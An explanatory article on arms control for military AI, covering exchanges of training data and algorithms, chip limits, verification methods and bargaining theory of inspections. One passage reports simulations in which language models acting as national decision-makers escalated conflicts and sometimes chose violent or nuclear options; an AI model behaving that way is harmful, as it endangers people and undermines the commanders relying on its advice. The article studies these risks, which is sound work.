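# Arms control for military AI: exchanging algorithms and training data, limiting AI chips, and verifying both

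## Military AI, its ingredients and what verification means

Arms control for military AI is the attempt to make armed forces' use of artificial intelligence less dangerous through agreements between states. Many proposals would ban certain autonomous weapons or require humans to make the decision to use force. Two other approaches deal with the ingredients of military AI. States could show each other the algorithms and training data behind their systems, or they could limit the specialised chips that train and run them. Rival states have adopted almost none of these measures, mainly because compliance is hard to verify. A government is unlikely to bind itself unless it can check whether its rival is complying, but it doesn't want the rival's inspectors to study software that it hopes will give it a military advantage.

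Artificial intelligence in this field nearly always means machine learning, in which software learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer, as older software does.

### What armed forces use AI for

A good deal of it is looking at video. Drones send back far more footage than soldiers can watch, so Ukraine runs software that goes through the footage and marks enemy equipment. By the figures in the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, the system handles more than 100,000 video streams a month and finds 70% of enemy targets in real time. (A detection rate alone leaves open how often the software marks a tractor as a tank.)

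Similar software steers drones. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* explains that a drone with machine vision can store an image of its target and stay locked on while the target moves. This matters most in the last stretch of a flight, where jamming often cuts the pilot's radio link. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a think-tank study based on interviews with Ukrainian officers and drone makers, reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. Some of the interviewees sell the product, so the exact size of the increase should be treated with some caution. CSIS also found that people still decide whether to attack. Russia has since gone further. In October 2025, Ukrainian forces intercepted a V2U, a strike drone that selects its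 own targets, according to Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine*.

Away from the front, AI sorts intelligence and advises commanders. The US military uses the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that merges intelligence from many sources and speeds up the choice of targets. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that its users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 in September. According to the same article, a Pentagon official told a conference that Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during that year's campaign against Iran. Ukraine's forces also use Palantir software. *General AI* (The Insider, 2026) describes how Gotham, another Palantir product, uses satellites, radar, bank transactions and social media to find links that an analyst might miss.

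### A tank classifier, from order to battlefield

An army might want software that marks tanks in drone images. Such a program is a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, here "tank" and "not a tank". The army starts with only a goal, perhaps a page of requirements stating which vehicles count as tanks, at what distance the program must recognize them, and how many false alarms the gunners will tolerate.

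The army then needs pictures. Drones and cameras are physical objects, but the footage they record is a file. People draw a box around each vehicle in the frames and type in what it is. Their labels are stored in another file, and together with the images they form the training data. Ukraine's collection holds 5 million annotated frames, covering tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones. Digital State, a Ukrainian government site, says that people labelled it by hand. The defence ministry considers a dataset of that scale and quality virtually impossible for a private company to build, but anyone who got hold of the disk could copy the files in an afternoon.

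The learning algorithm is the procedure and code that turn these examples into a classifier. It is also a file, and often not secret. CSIS found Ukrainian engineers adapting open-source computer vision software. If that is typical, exchanging algorithms alone would reveal little, because armies' classifiers differ mainly in their data.

Training is the stage with the most hardware in it. The model begins as a large set of numbers, its weights, with more or less random values. The algorithm feeds it a labelled image and the model returns a probability, say 0.3 that the picture contains a tank. If there is a tank in it, 0.3 is a poor answer, and the algorithm calculates for every weight which way a small change would have reduced the error. It then makes that change:

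new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the error with respect to that weight)

After many passes through the images the errors become small. All this arithmetic runs on AI chips, which occupy buildings and draw electricity. The amount of arithmetic, called compute, varies enormously between systems, and a tank classifier needs relatively little. CSIS describes Ukrainian firms deliberately training small models on small datasets so that they will run on cheap chips. Secrecy also limits where a model can be trained. A senior official told Harper's conference that the US Defense Department cannot train a model on classified data in a commercial data centre and wants Congress to pay for government-owned ones.

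Training produces one file of weights. The file fits on a memory card, and every copy works as well as the original.

To put the classifier into a weapon, a manufacturer loads the file onto a compact module, which consists of a chip, its software and sometimes a camera. The module gives inspectors a physical object to examine, but they can't learn much from it, since the same module can go into a small quadcopter, a long-range drone or a gun turret on a ground vehicle. According to CSIS, an adversary can replicate captured hardware within weeks, so Ukrainian makers encrypt the software on board.

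Developers keep retraining the classifier because it gets worse when the enemy paints the tanks differently or puts cages and decoys on the field. UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?* reports that Ukraine adds new footage to its training data every day. After retraining, the same drones receive a new weights file but look exactly as they did before.

### Exchanges and limits

In the strict sense, arms control is an agreement between states to limit the development, production, possession or use of certain weapons or their components. A confidence-building measure is milder and usually voluntary. Without giving up any weapons, a state shares information or gives notice so that others can understand its military conduct more easily.

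For the army in the example, an exchange would mean giving a rival some of its tank images, its learning code, or a description of either. A limit would cap the chips it may own or use. The two can overlap, since a treaty that limits weapons often requires the parties to exchange data about them. An exchange without a limit is a confidence-building measure. To verify an exchange, an inspector has to establish that the files are genuine, for example that the images are the ones the army used to train its real classifier and not a tidier set prepared for the inspection. Verifying a limit requires the inspector to look for chips that the army did not declare.

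### Verification and Nitze's standard

Verification means collecting and judging information to decide whether a state is keeping an agreement. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, takes this definition from United Nations usage and warns against confusing it with the computer science term, which means analysing whether software behaves as expected. A classifier could pass every such software test and still violate a treaty.

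The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* divides verification into five parts. Treaty language defines what is allowed. Satellites or inspectors then gather data in the monitoring stage, and analysts use the data to work out what a country is doing. In evaluation, political leaders decide whether those findings amount to a violation, and in resolution they decide how to respond. Only monitoring and analysis are technical. The data nearly always leave some doubt, and the Research Service calls evaluation an essentially political process.

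Allan Krass, writing in 1985 for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, assumed that verification could not give total certainty and asked how much evasion would matter militarily. American officials came to rely on Paul Nitze's standard for how much doubt is tolerable. Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defense, gave it in Senate hearings on the INF Treaty, the 1987 agreement by which the United States and the Soviet Union scrapped their intermediate-range missiles. According to Hafemeister (2005), in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, the standard is that verification is effective if, when the other side breaks the limits "in any militarily significant way", one can detect the violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit.

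So the standard has a threshold of size and a deadline. The Carnegie Endowment (2020) puts the deadline at the point where the cheating party gains a strategic advantage, which can be written as

time to detect + time to respond < time until the violation pays off

By design, the standard does not cover small violations. Secretary of State James Baker addressed this in 1992 by adding that verification should also reveal patterns of marginal violations that pose no immediate risk. Mittelsteadt thinks a regime that misses the deadline may still be worth having, because a state that is unsure whether inspectors will catch it has some reason not to cheat.

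According to the press report *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*, Nitze told senators that no verification regime could rule out missiles hidden somewhere in the Soviet Union. But he argued that a hidden force would decay, because the INF Treaty banned flight tests and without them the Soviets would trust their concealed missiles less each year.

Software removes much of that reassurance. A stored weights file does not corrode, and an army can test it on recorded images indoors, out of satellites' view. A hidden classifier becomes less accurate as the enemy's vehicles change, but the army can update it with footage it is already collecting. The right-hand side of the inequality also shrinks, because a forbidden model, once trained, can reach thousands of drones as fast as their crews can load it, whereas a secret missile force takes years to build. It is less clear what would count as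 militarily significant. One somewhat better tank classifier probably would not, and there is no agreed scale for judging it.

### Why missiles are easier to count

The Deep Cuts Commission, a group of American, Russian and German arms control specialists, describes checking the number of defined objects, such as missiles, as probably the most basic verification task in the nuclear field. According to Hafemeister, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and 825 launchers under the INF Treaty. Tank classifiers are harder to count, because an army might have one file, ten thousand copies of it, or a new version for every week of the war, and it could delete them all before an inspection and restore them afterwards.

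A classifier does not look military. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) argues that AI differs from landmines and missiles because it is an enabling technology with countless civilian uses, so an absolute ban on its military applications is probably unachievable. Kakissis (2026), in *Both Russia and Ukraine are using AI-powered drones on the battlefield*, reports that a company in Ukraine that grew rich on cameras for watching pets now equips attack drones with image recognition. An inspector visiting the firm a few years ago would have found civilian work, such as training software to recognise cats.

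Inspectors can learn less from a model's weights than from ordinary code. In ordinary code, they can look for the line that permits the weapon to fire and read the conditions attached to it. A model's weights are millions of numbers, and no single number stands for "tank" or "fire". Engineers can test the model on pictures they choose, but they cannot tell from the weights how it will respond to a picture nobody has tried. An update can also replace the version inspectors saw, so their findings can quickly go out of date.

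Secrecy makes all of this worse. Unlike an inspector who counts missiles, one who receives a classifier's weights acquires the classifier itself. The training images are nearly as sensitive, because they reveal how good the army's cameras are and which of a rival's disguises have failed.

Unlike the other ingredients, chips are physical objects. Factories make them in known places, and running large numbers of them takes large buildings and a lot of power. This is why proposals for limits often focus on chips. However, chips are as dual-use as the software, and Mittelsteadt notes that a small drone may use an ordinary processor instead of an AI chip.

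### Tools for checking without seeing

Most proposals for getting around the secrecy problem draw on four techniques, three from computer security and one from nuclear inspections.

A hash commitment is a short digital fingerprint of a file. In Mittelsteadt's example, a standard function turns the 39,808 words of the Book of Genesis into a string of 64 characters. A slight change to the text produces a completely different string, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the text. The army could hand over the fingerprint of its tank images now, after adding some random data to the images so that the rival cannot test guesses. If inspectors ever see the images, they can recompute the string and compare. A match means that the file has not changed since, but it does not show that the army ever trained anything on it.

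Attestation is a signed report from a chip or computer that identifies its hardware and the software it is running. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip, the chip uses the key to sign a fingerprint of the software it has loaded, and an inspector checks the signature from outside. The inspector therefore has to trust the chip and the company that made it, which is awkward when that company belongs to one of the two rivals.

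A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical way for a state to convince others that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, an army might prove that the model with a given fingerprint recognises at least 95% of the tanks in an agreed set of test images, without sharing the model's weights. Producing such a proof takes far more computing than running the model, and the proof covers only the fingerprinted file, which may not be the one installed in the army's drones.

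Information barriers come from work on inspecting nuclear warheads, where the measurements that would identify a warhead would also reveal its design. The inspectors' instrument takes the measurement inside a sealed box and displays only a green or red light. For AI, the box would be a computer that examines the classifier or its training data and returns a yes or no. The host must trust that the box does not leak, and the inspector must trust that the host has not rigged it, so both sides need to take part in building it or be able to take a copy apart.

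## What experts have proposed that states exchange or limit

These tools help only after states agree on what to check. Proposals come mostly from researchers at universities, think tanks and AI companies, who rely on their own judgement and on comparisons with older weapons. Rival armies have not tried the more demanding proposals.

### Data, classifiers, models and weapons

Thomas Reinhold, a German computer scientist who works on arms control, examined each component of military AI in a 2022 book chapter, *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*. In his scheme, states could place controls on the data, the classifier, the model or the finished weapon. For the army's tank classifier, a rule on data might keep pictures of people out of the training set, so the program never learns to find soldiers. A rule on the classifier might fix the categories it may report. States might also restrict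 who can copy the model's weights into other weapons, or cap the number of drones that carry the software.

Reinhold also lists what states could disclose, including samples of training data and the features a classifier detects (the parts of a picture it responds to). He suggests ways to check these disclosures, such as retraining on the disclosed data and running the classifier on a test set.

These disclosures would harm the army to very different degrees. Sample images would reveal the quality of its cameras, but a list of features could do more damage, because a rival who learns that the classifier depends on the gun barrel can tell its crews to cover the barrel. Unfortunately, the list is also more informative, since it describes how the program works, which a handful of pictures does not. The learning code is probably the least harmful thing to disclose, since such code is usually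 open source, as SIPRI also notes.

### Test results instead of designs

In *AI and International Stability* (CNAS, 2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggest instead that armed forces publish how they test AI systems but withhold their data, designs and other technical details. The United States already does something similar with legal reviews of new weapons. It urges other countries to carry out strict reviews but doesn't release its own reviews of particular weapons.

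The danger is a race in which each army skips tests because it believes its rival is skipping them. If the army with the tank classifier knew its rival spends months on trials, it would have less reason to rush. But an adversary who learns to test properly will also field better weapons. CNAS acknowledges this and leaves governments to judge whether to fear a reliable enemy system more than an accident-prone one.

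In 2023, OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab held a workshop on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie et al., 2023), the workshop's proceedings, lists measures including crisis hotlines, incident reports, watermarks on AI-generated content, joint exercises and "dataset and evaluation sharing". Its 23 named authors come from companies, universities and think tanks, none of which is Chinese or Russian.

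The datasets in that last item are collections of requests that a chatbot should refuse, such as dangerous questions about chemistry or biology. AI companies would share them so that every company's model learns to refuse such requests. The proposal recommends starting with information that is already public. It would not require any army to share its images of tanks.

System cards come closer to an exchange between armies. A system card explains what a model is for, where it fails and how it did in tests, without the details a rival would need to copy it. Outsiders have trouble checking these cards, though, and the workshop authors note that adversaries may have reasons to exaggerate or understate what their models can do. They therefore also want joint red teaming, in which testers use a model as a malicious user would and record what it does.

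Four of the workshop's participants, two from OpenAI and two from Berkeley, later turned this into a proposal for states, *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024). It suggests that governments exchange red-team findings and the results of evaluations, which are standard tests of what a model can do. Countries that have signed the US-led political declaration on responsible military AI could start these exchanges. States could also hold private joint exercises in which each side watches the other's model at work. If enough trust developed, they could then exchange the testers' prompts and questionnaires about the data.

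Their best argument for disclosing software faults concerns accidents. Suppose a drone attacks a vehicle on the wrong side of a border. The government that owns the drone says its software malfunctioned, but the other government has little reason to believe this. If the drone's owner had disclosed that fault a year earlier, the explanation would be more credible and retaliation less likely.

However, a government that discloses a fault also shows its rival how to fool the software. Shoker and colleagues reasonably argue that test results are unlikely to reveal how a developer built its model, but an enemy who knows that a classifier misses tanks in snow can exploit that without knowing how it was built. Shoker and colleagues concede that red teams get only a partial view, because nobody has time to try every prompt. A dishonest government could also submit a weaker model for testing than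 the one it uses in the field.

### What delegates would accept

UNIDIR, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, put similar ideas to governments. Puscas's *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* followed up an earlier UNIDIR study of AI risks with a list of ten possible measures. In May 2024, delegates from all the UN's regional groups discussed the list in private and gave each measure two scores from 1 to 4, one for political acceptability and one for likely impact.

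The delegates found public commitments by states to write national AI strategies most acceptable (3.7), but expected less impact from them (3.3). Regular talks between armed forces about scenarios that might escalate scored well on both measures, at 3.4 and 3.5. Agreements on particular high-risk uses, possibly including promises not to use AI for certain purposes, scored 3.6 for impact and 3.2 for acceptability. The delegates were least keen on a new UN expert group, at 2.5 and 2.7.

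None of the ten measures involves sharing algorithms or training data, or capping chips, so the scores offer only indirect evidence about those steps. Publishing general information about how a state reviews the legality of its AI weapons scored 3.0 for acceptability, while paying to train other countries' reviewers scored 3.3. The gap is small and comes from a single meeting, which Puscas warns does not represent all UN members. Still, if delegates hesitate to describe their legal procedures, they are unlikely to welcome inspections of model weights.

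### Four routes to verification

*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023), an article that shares its title with Reinhold's chapter, studies earlier attempts to restrict weapons, from the papal bans on the crossbow to New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals. It then describes four ways states might verify limits on AI: inspecting the software, restricting a weapon's physical features, regulating its visible behaviour, and controlling the computing hardware.

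Inspecting the software is the most direct way to verify compliance, but some experts consider it weak because the software can be updated after an inspection. A device on each weapon could report every software change, but an army that improved its permitted software just before a war would then set off an alarm when one would be most dangerous. Alternatively, manufacturers could build the permitted program into hardware that nobody can rewrite. This would severely limit a tank classifier, which needs constant retraining.

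A weapon's physical features are easier to check than whether it has AI on board, so states that feared swarms of small armed drones could ban all small armed drones. Lamberth and Scharre compare this to Cold War treaties that restricted whole classes of missiles, including conventional ones, because a ban on only the nuclear-armed ones would have been harder to verify. Armies would also have to give up remotely piloted drones, which Ukraine and Russia would be very unlikely to accept today.

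The third route sets rules for conduct and leaves both hardware and code alone. A rival can observe conduct without reading a system's code. In 2021, CNAS proposed a version of this, an "international autonomous incidents agreement" based on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. States could agree, for instance, that an uncrewed ship will fire only if fired on first. They could also mark autonomous craft with lights, paint or radio signals, and keep them out of disputed areas.

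Lamberth and Scharre point out that a ship's good conduct in peacetime is weak evidence of how it will behave after its next software update. Some military AI, such as software in a nuclear command centre, has no outward behaviour to watch. Similar agreements also have a mixed record. CNAS credits the 1972 agreement with reducing the risk of accidental escalation, but incidents between the United States and China have continued despite their agreements of this kind for ships and aircraft.

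Finally, states could restrict AI chips or large computing sites. Lamberth and Scharre favor this approach partly because it would work even if some chips were smuggled. Developers train the leading models on thousands of chips running for weeks, so a few smuggled chips would not be enough to train one. But running a model takes much less compute than training it, so chip limits do little against someone who steals or downloads a finished model.

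Better algorithms also erode a fixed cap. The compute needed to reach a given accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. At that pace it falls to a sixteenth in three years:

(1/2)^(36 months ÷ 9 months) = 1/16

If a cap were set just low enough to rule out some ability, three years later it would allow about sixteen times the compute that ability requires. For similar reasons, the workshop held by Shoker and colleagues judged that hardware controls would probably not be enough to prevent misuse. No plausible cap would stop an army from training a model as small as one that recognizes tanks.

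### Inspecting military AI and monitoring its compute

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) propose combining inspection with monitoring of compute. Both work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States. They presented it at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, as a position paper, which argues for a view and need not report new experiments.

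They worry more about large language models that help commanders decide than about tank classifiers. As evidence they cite 2024 simulations by Rivera and colleagues in which five language models acted as national decision-makers. All five escalated conflicts, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. Xu and colleagues obtained similar results with 12 newer models in 2025. Simulated crises may not predict real ones well, but these results explain why a state might want to know which language models the other side's generals use for advice.

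Under Fujimoto and Benz's inspection plan, the parties would first have to agree on which capabilities to prohibit and how to measure them. They would then negotiate which of the weights, code, training data and logs inspectors may see, and how to protect secrets during the inspection. Several states would take part in the inspections, whereas current AI commitments mostly leave developers to verify their own compliance. Fujimoto and Benz also want continued monitoring to confirm that dangerous capabilities are absent, and human oversight for as long as the parties cannot agree on definitions.

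Logs, the new item here, are records of what a system did. Inspectors could use them to learn how an army has used a model, which they cannot learn from the weights. The tank classifier's log might contain every image it processed, the resulting classification and the time. Inspectors could check it to see whether the army kept to the agreed uses. They could also learn where the army's drones had been flying, so armies would probably guard the logs as closely as the weights.

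Even with all four components, inspectors could not answer the main question, which is whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. Fujimoto and Benz write that no method exists for verifying this. Interpretability researchers try to explain neural networks by breaking them into understandable pieces, but Fujimoto and Benz don't think these methods yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. They contrast this with nuclear inspections, where inspectors can measure a physical quantity such as neutron emissions and compare it with an agreed standard.

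In the second half of the plan, the participating countries would build a tamper-resistant system to track how much compute each uses to develop military AI, much as existing networks monitor nuclear activity. The system would track only military AI because rules covering all advanced AI would raise objections about innovation, privacy and economic competitiveness.

Such a system makes sense only if more compute means more danger. Fujimoto and Benz hypothesize that this link is stronger in military applications than in AI generally. They want experiments on how the amount of compute affects AI's abilities in autonomous weapons, tactical decision-making and strategic planning, and they would limit compute only if the results were robust. Quite possibly, the hypothesis holds for a large model that plans campaigns but fails for a small one that steers a drone into a trench.

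A monitor who counted only military compute could also miss most of the training behind a military model. The paper describes defence contractors forming partnerships with AI companies to use frontier models. In such a partnership, the company has already done the expensive training as civilian work, and the military version may need only a little additional training, which is all the monitor would see. The government-owned data centres that the Pentagon wants would give inspectors some identifiable military buildings, but the models used there might still come from civilian data centres.

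### The measures compared

| Measure | What states hand over or cap | Danger it should reduce | What a cheater would hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples of training data (Reinhold) | Some of the labelled examples | Weapons trained to find forbidden targets | The rest of the data |
| Features a classifier detects (Reinhold) | A description of what it responds to | Weapons that confuse civilian and military objects | A second classifier |
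| Openness about testing (CNAS) | An account of test procedures | A rush to field untested weapons | Skipped or failed tests |
| Red-team and evaluation results (Shoker and colleagues) | Test findings, later perhaps prompts and data questionnaires | Accidents that a rival mistakes for attacks | Bad results, or a stronger model |
| Rules of conduct for autonomous craft (CNAS) | Limits on behaviour near other forces | Clashes that escalate | A wartime version of the software |
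| Ban on a type of armed drone (Lamberth and Scharre) | Every drone of that type, with or without AI | Swarms of cheap autonomous weapons | Stored drones, or civilian ones ready for arming |
| Limits on AI chips (Lamberth and Scharre) | Chips or large computing sites | Spread of the most capable models | Undeclared chips, or a copied model |
| Inspection of components (Fujimoto and Benz) | Weights, code, training data and logs | Escalation by AI that advises commanders | A second model, or edited logs |
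| Monitoring of military compute (Fujimoto and Benz) | Compute used to develop military AI | Dangerous abilities that grow with compute | Military training passed off as civilian |

A state that cheated on these proposals would mostly be hiding files. Only the drone ban and the chip limits would force it to hide many physical objects, and those two measures would also restrict its army the most.

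### Hard limits or voluntary steps

Reinhold argues for hard limits. Several of the others think states will accept only voluntary measures for now. CNAS argues that expecting armed forces to do without AI is no more reasonable than expecting them to do without computers or electricity. Shoker and colleagues observed in 2024 that governments had been leaving nuclear treaties and that campaigns to ban autonomous weapons had failed. Voluntary measures don't need US congressional approval, and they may survive a crisis. Russia, for example, kept sharing information about missile launches with the United States after invading Ukraine.

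In *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures around Artificial Intelligence*, Romansky (2025) attributes the deadlock in international talks partly to governments' fear of restricting themselves while their rivals stay free. She sees confidence-building measures as the way out, and she defines them to include data exchanges and verification agreements as well as hotlines and dialogue. In *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Miotto proposes building on an existing European arrangement for exchanging military information. *Trust by Design?* (2025), a policy brief, calls for the United States and China to declare common principles, notify each other of incidents and set up joint verification. According to UNIDIR (2026), the UN Secretary-General has asked his advisory board on disarmament to study confidence-building measures during 2026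 and 2027.

A state can drop a voluntary measure when relations turn bad, which is when its rival needs it most. The workshop paper cites February 2023, when China's military refused a hotline call from the American defence secretary after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. CNAS warns that a country that invests less in military AI because it trusts others to follow a code of conduct will be exposed if they cheat. Puscas reports that a number of states in the UN talks on autonomous weapons insist that voluntary measures must not replace a binding treaty.

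Lamberth and Scharre find from historical cases that legal status has made little difference to whether arms control succeeds. Countries broke binding rules on poison gas in the First World War, yet Washington and Moscow held back from deploying neutron bombs without any formal agreement. Restraint depended mostly on fear that the other side would respond in kind. This weakens the case for insisting on a treaty, but informal restraint is difficult too, since a government can respond in kind only to something it notices. Hidden changes to software are therefore a problem with or without a treaty. The historical cases also suggest that complete bans work better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances, and that states rarely give up a weapon they find very useful.

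Fujimoto and Benz stand between the camps. They propose intrusive inspections but write that it may be too early for AI arms control, in which case they would begin with confidence-building measures. New START expired in February 2026, and they doubt that states with advanced military AI would currently be willing to open it to others. They also compare AI with biology, where decades of negotiation have failed to give the Biological Weapons Convention a formal verification system because private firms do much of the work, the knowledge is widespread and most of the technology is dual-use. The same conditions apply to AI, and software makes verification even harder.

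Lamberth and Scharre note that states may find it easier to ban a weapon before their armed forces depend on it. That moment has probably passed for software that finds targets, since American and Ukrainian forces already rely on it. Hard limits look more achievable for weapons that armed forces do not yet have. In 2021 CNAS knew of no country that had deployed an uncrewed nuclear-armed bomber or submarine, and it suggested that the nuclear powers agree never to do so.

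## The bargaining theory of inspection and secrecy

States refused inspections long before they had software to hide. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) treat this refusal as a bargaining problem. An arms race costs both sides a great deal, so an agreement to avoid one should leave both better off, yet such agreements are rare. Coe and Vaynman think fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation, can't be the whole explanation, because a state could remove its rival's fear by letting inspectors go wherever they like.

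States seldom agree to limit arms, because inspections reveal more than whether a state is complying. Inspectors who search a base for forbidden missiles also learn how to attack it. Monitoring must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating without giving the inspecting side an advantage worth exploiting. Sometimes no level of access meets both conditions, so the states keep arming.

### A deal in numbers

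Suppose two rival armies are negotiating a ban on some kind of targeting software. (The numbers here are invented.) An army that cheats gains 10 if nobody notices and loses 10 if inspectors catch it. If p is the chance of detection, cheating is worth on average

10 × (1 − p) − 10 × p = 10 − 20p

This is negative only when p is above one half, so inspectors need enough access to catch a cheat more than half the time.

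Now suppose that this much access also exposes secrets worth 6, such as how well the army's cameras work at night. Keeping to the ban saves the army 4 in development costs. Since 4 − 6 = −2, the army refuses the inspections, even if it doesn't intend to cheat. If an information barrier cuts the exposure to 3 but gives inspectors the same chance of detecting cheating, the army accepts, because 4 − 3 = 1. Its incentive to cheat is unchanged, so the inspections still deter it from cheating.

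Coe and Vaynman's own model runs over many rounds. One state may secretly arm, and the other watches and can respond with an attack or by arming too. A deal that relies only on spies and satellites can hold if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given round, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is what the deal saves the two states together, G is the cheater's gain from having the new weapon instead of facing punishment, k is the cost of one round of cheating, and δ is the weight a state gives to the next round relative to this one. The left side is the most that a cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the faster a state can arm, the more closely its rival must watch it. Military software would therefore need especially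 close monitoring, because an army can retrain it in days.

The first λ on the left reflects an assumption that a new weapon becomes known as soon as it exists, because its owner wants to bargain with it. That assumption fits a nuclear bomb better than a tank classifier, which is most useful while the enemy doesn't know which disguises fail against it. If a successful cheat stays hidden, deterrence depends on τ alone.

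Letting inspectors in raises τ. If they learned only whether the state was complying, the model implies that some deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon. With perfect monitoring, a cheater would get only what it could have had without an agreement, and both sides would save money until it cheated. Exposure removes this guarantee because the inspecting state may then be able to win a war or an arms race more cheaply, and it cannot credibly promise to ignore what it has learned.

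### Palaces, empty stockrooms and a missile factory

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three historical rivalries. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors had to establish whether Iraq had given up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. Iraq had suspended them by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed visits to presidential palaces and to the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and guarding Saddam Hussein. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was backing attempts to overthrow him. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the refusals as evidence of hidden weapons.

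Between the world wars, Britain's Admiralty opposed inspections because they would have revealed that some stocks of war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level". France might then have concluded that Britain could not honour its promise to defend it. Large warships were easier to limit because they took years to build, mostly in the open. Spies could count them, so the naval treaties did without inspectors.

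In the INF talks, the United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that it didn't want Soviet inspectors in its own plants. Its negotiators later devised a sensor for a Soviet missile factory that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The sensor was effectively an information barrier. The Soviet leadership also changed its mind about the danger of inspection, deciding that its generals were mostly protecting waste and incompetence. So the 6 in the example is partly a political judgement, and the people who supply the figure may have reasons to inflate it.

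The documents are good evidence that officials worried about exposure, but we can't tell from them how much this mattered compared with everything else that divided the governments. No archive could settle Coe and Vaynman's claim that the 2003 Iraq War would have been avoided without the trade-off.

### Where data, algorithms and chips fall

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) describes technologies by two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. Integration is how widely armed forces and civilian industry use the technology. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses are hard to tell apart, and they see more unrelated secrets when the technology is widely used.

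| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: treaties with several kinds of monitoring | Warships and aircraft: treaties that rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material: treaties with intrusive inspections | Drones and cyber weapons: no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe sorted 24 weapons technologies this way, some of them twice because they changed over time. They call the bottom right corner the "dead zone". Of its five cases, only biotechnology produced a treaty, and that treaty has major verification problems. Talks on anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s show why agreement is hard there. The Soviet Union wanted a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, because a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. The Americans insisted that the shuttle was civilian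 but struggled to find a way to prove it.

Vaynman and Volpe used only five cases and classified them themselves. In an earlier article, Vaynman and Coe credited better satellites for the 1970s missile treaties, while Vaynman and Volpe stress that military missiles had moved into silos and stopped looking like space rockets. The difference matters for AI because engineers can build better sensors but can't easily make military software look different from civilian software.

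Vaynman and Volpe place military AI in the dead zone because any sign of its purpose is likely to be hidden in the code. Their definitions can also be applied to the components of a tank classifier, though the two did not sort components themselves.

Its learning algorithm is in the worst position on both variables, because the same code can train a pet camera or a targeting system and every industry uses it. Inspecting open-source code is harmless but proves almost nothing. Inspecting a leading laboratory's unpublished training methods could expose commercial as well as military secrets to the inspectors.

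Training data is a more mixed case. Hardly any civilian business needs millions of labelled pictures of tanks, so an inspector who opened the files would recognise their purpose. But the footage comes from cameras that the army uses on many other missions, so opening the files could also reveal secrets about those missions. With a language model, the inspector couldn't tell the purpose from the data, because much the same text can train an assistant for generals or for schoolchildren.

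Large numbers of chips are easy to find, but a data centre looks the same from outside whether it is training a shopping assistant or a war-planning model. States could get round this by limiting all large training runs, whatever their purpose. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from the 1920s and 1930s, when the powers could have banned all motorised vehicles, including civilian ones. Such a ban would have been much easier to check than one on military vehicles alone, but it would have deprived the civilian economy of cars and lorries.

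### How better monitoring can kill a deal

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026), the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, applies these ideas to a specific agreement. The United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute and accept monitoring of it. This is less ambitious than a cap, because neither country would have to stop, and each would only get a warning of what the other was doing. Daley places the large computing clusters used for such runs between missile silos and biotechnology, because they are big industrial sites but the same cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and weapons programmes.

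Even routine records from such a site can reveal a lot. Regular reports on chip use may show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a pattern of outages may show how reliable a country's computing is. Analysts could combine the reports with satellite pictures and data on power consumption and hiring. They could also store the reports and study them again with better software in five years, so a government has to consider what its rival might eventually work out.

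Daley expects a feedback loop in which a government that fears such inferences hands over less data, leaving its rival less certain and more inclined to demand access. Better AI analysis helps the rival detect an undeclared run, but also lets it extract more secrets from the same records. Domestic opponents of the agreement can then cite any remaining doubt to demand a stricter standard, which requires still more access. Daley takes this last step from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. His example is the 1963 dispute over whether a test ban needed three inspections a year or seven, which he treats as a political disagreement about how much doubt was tolerable.

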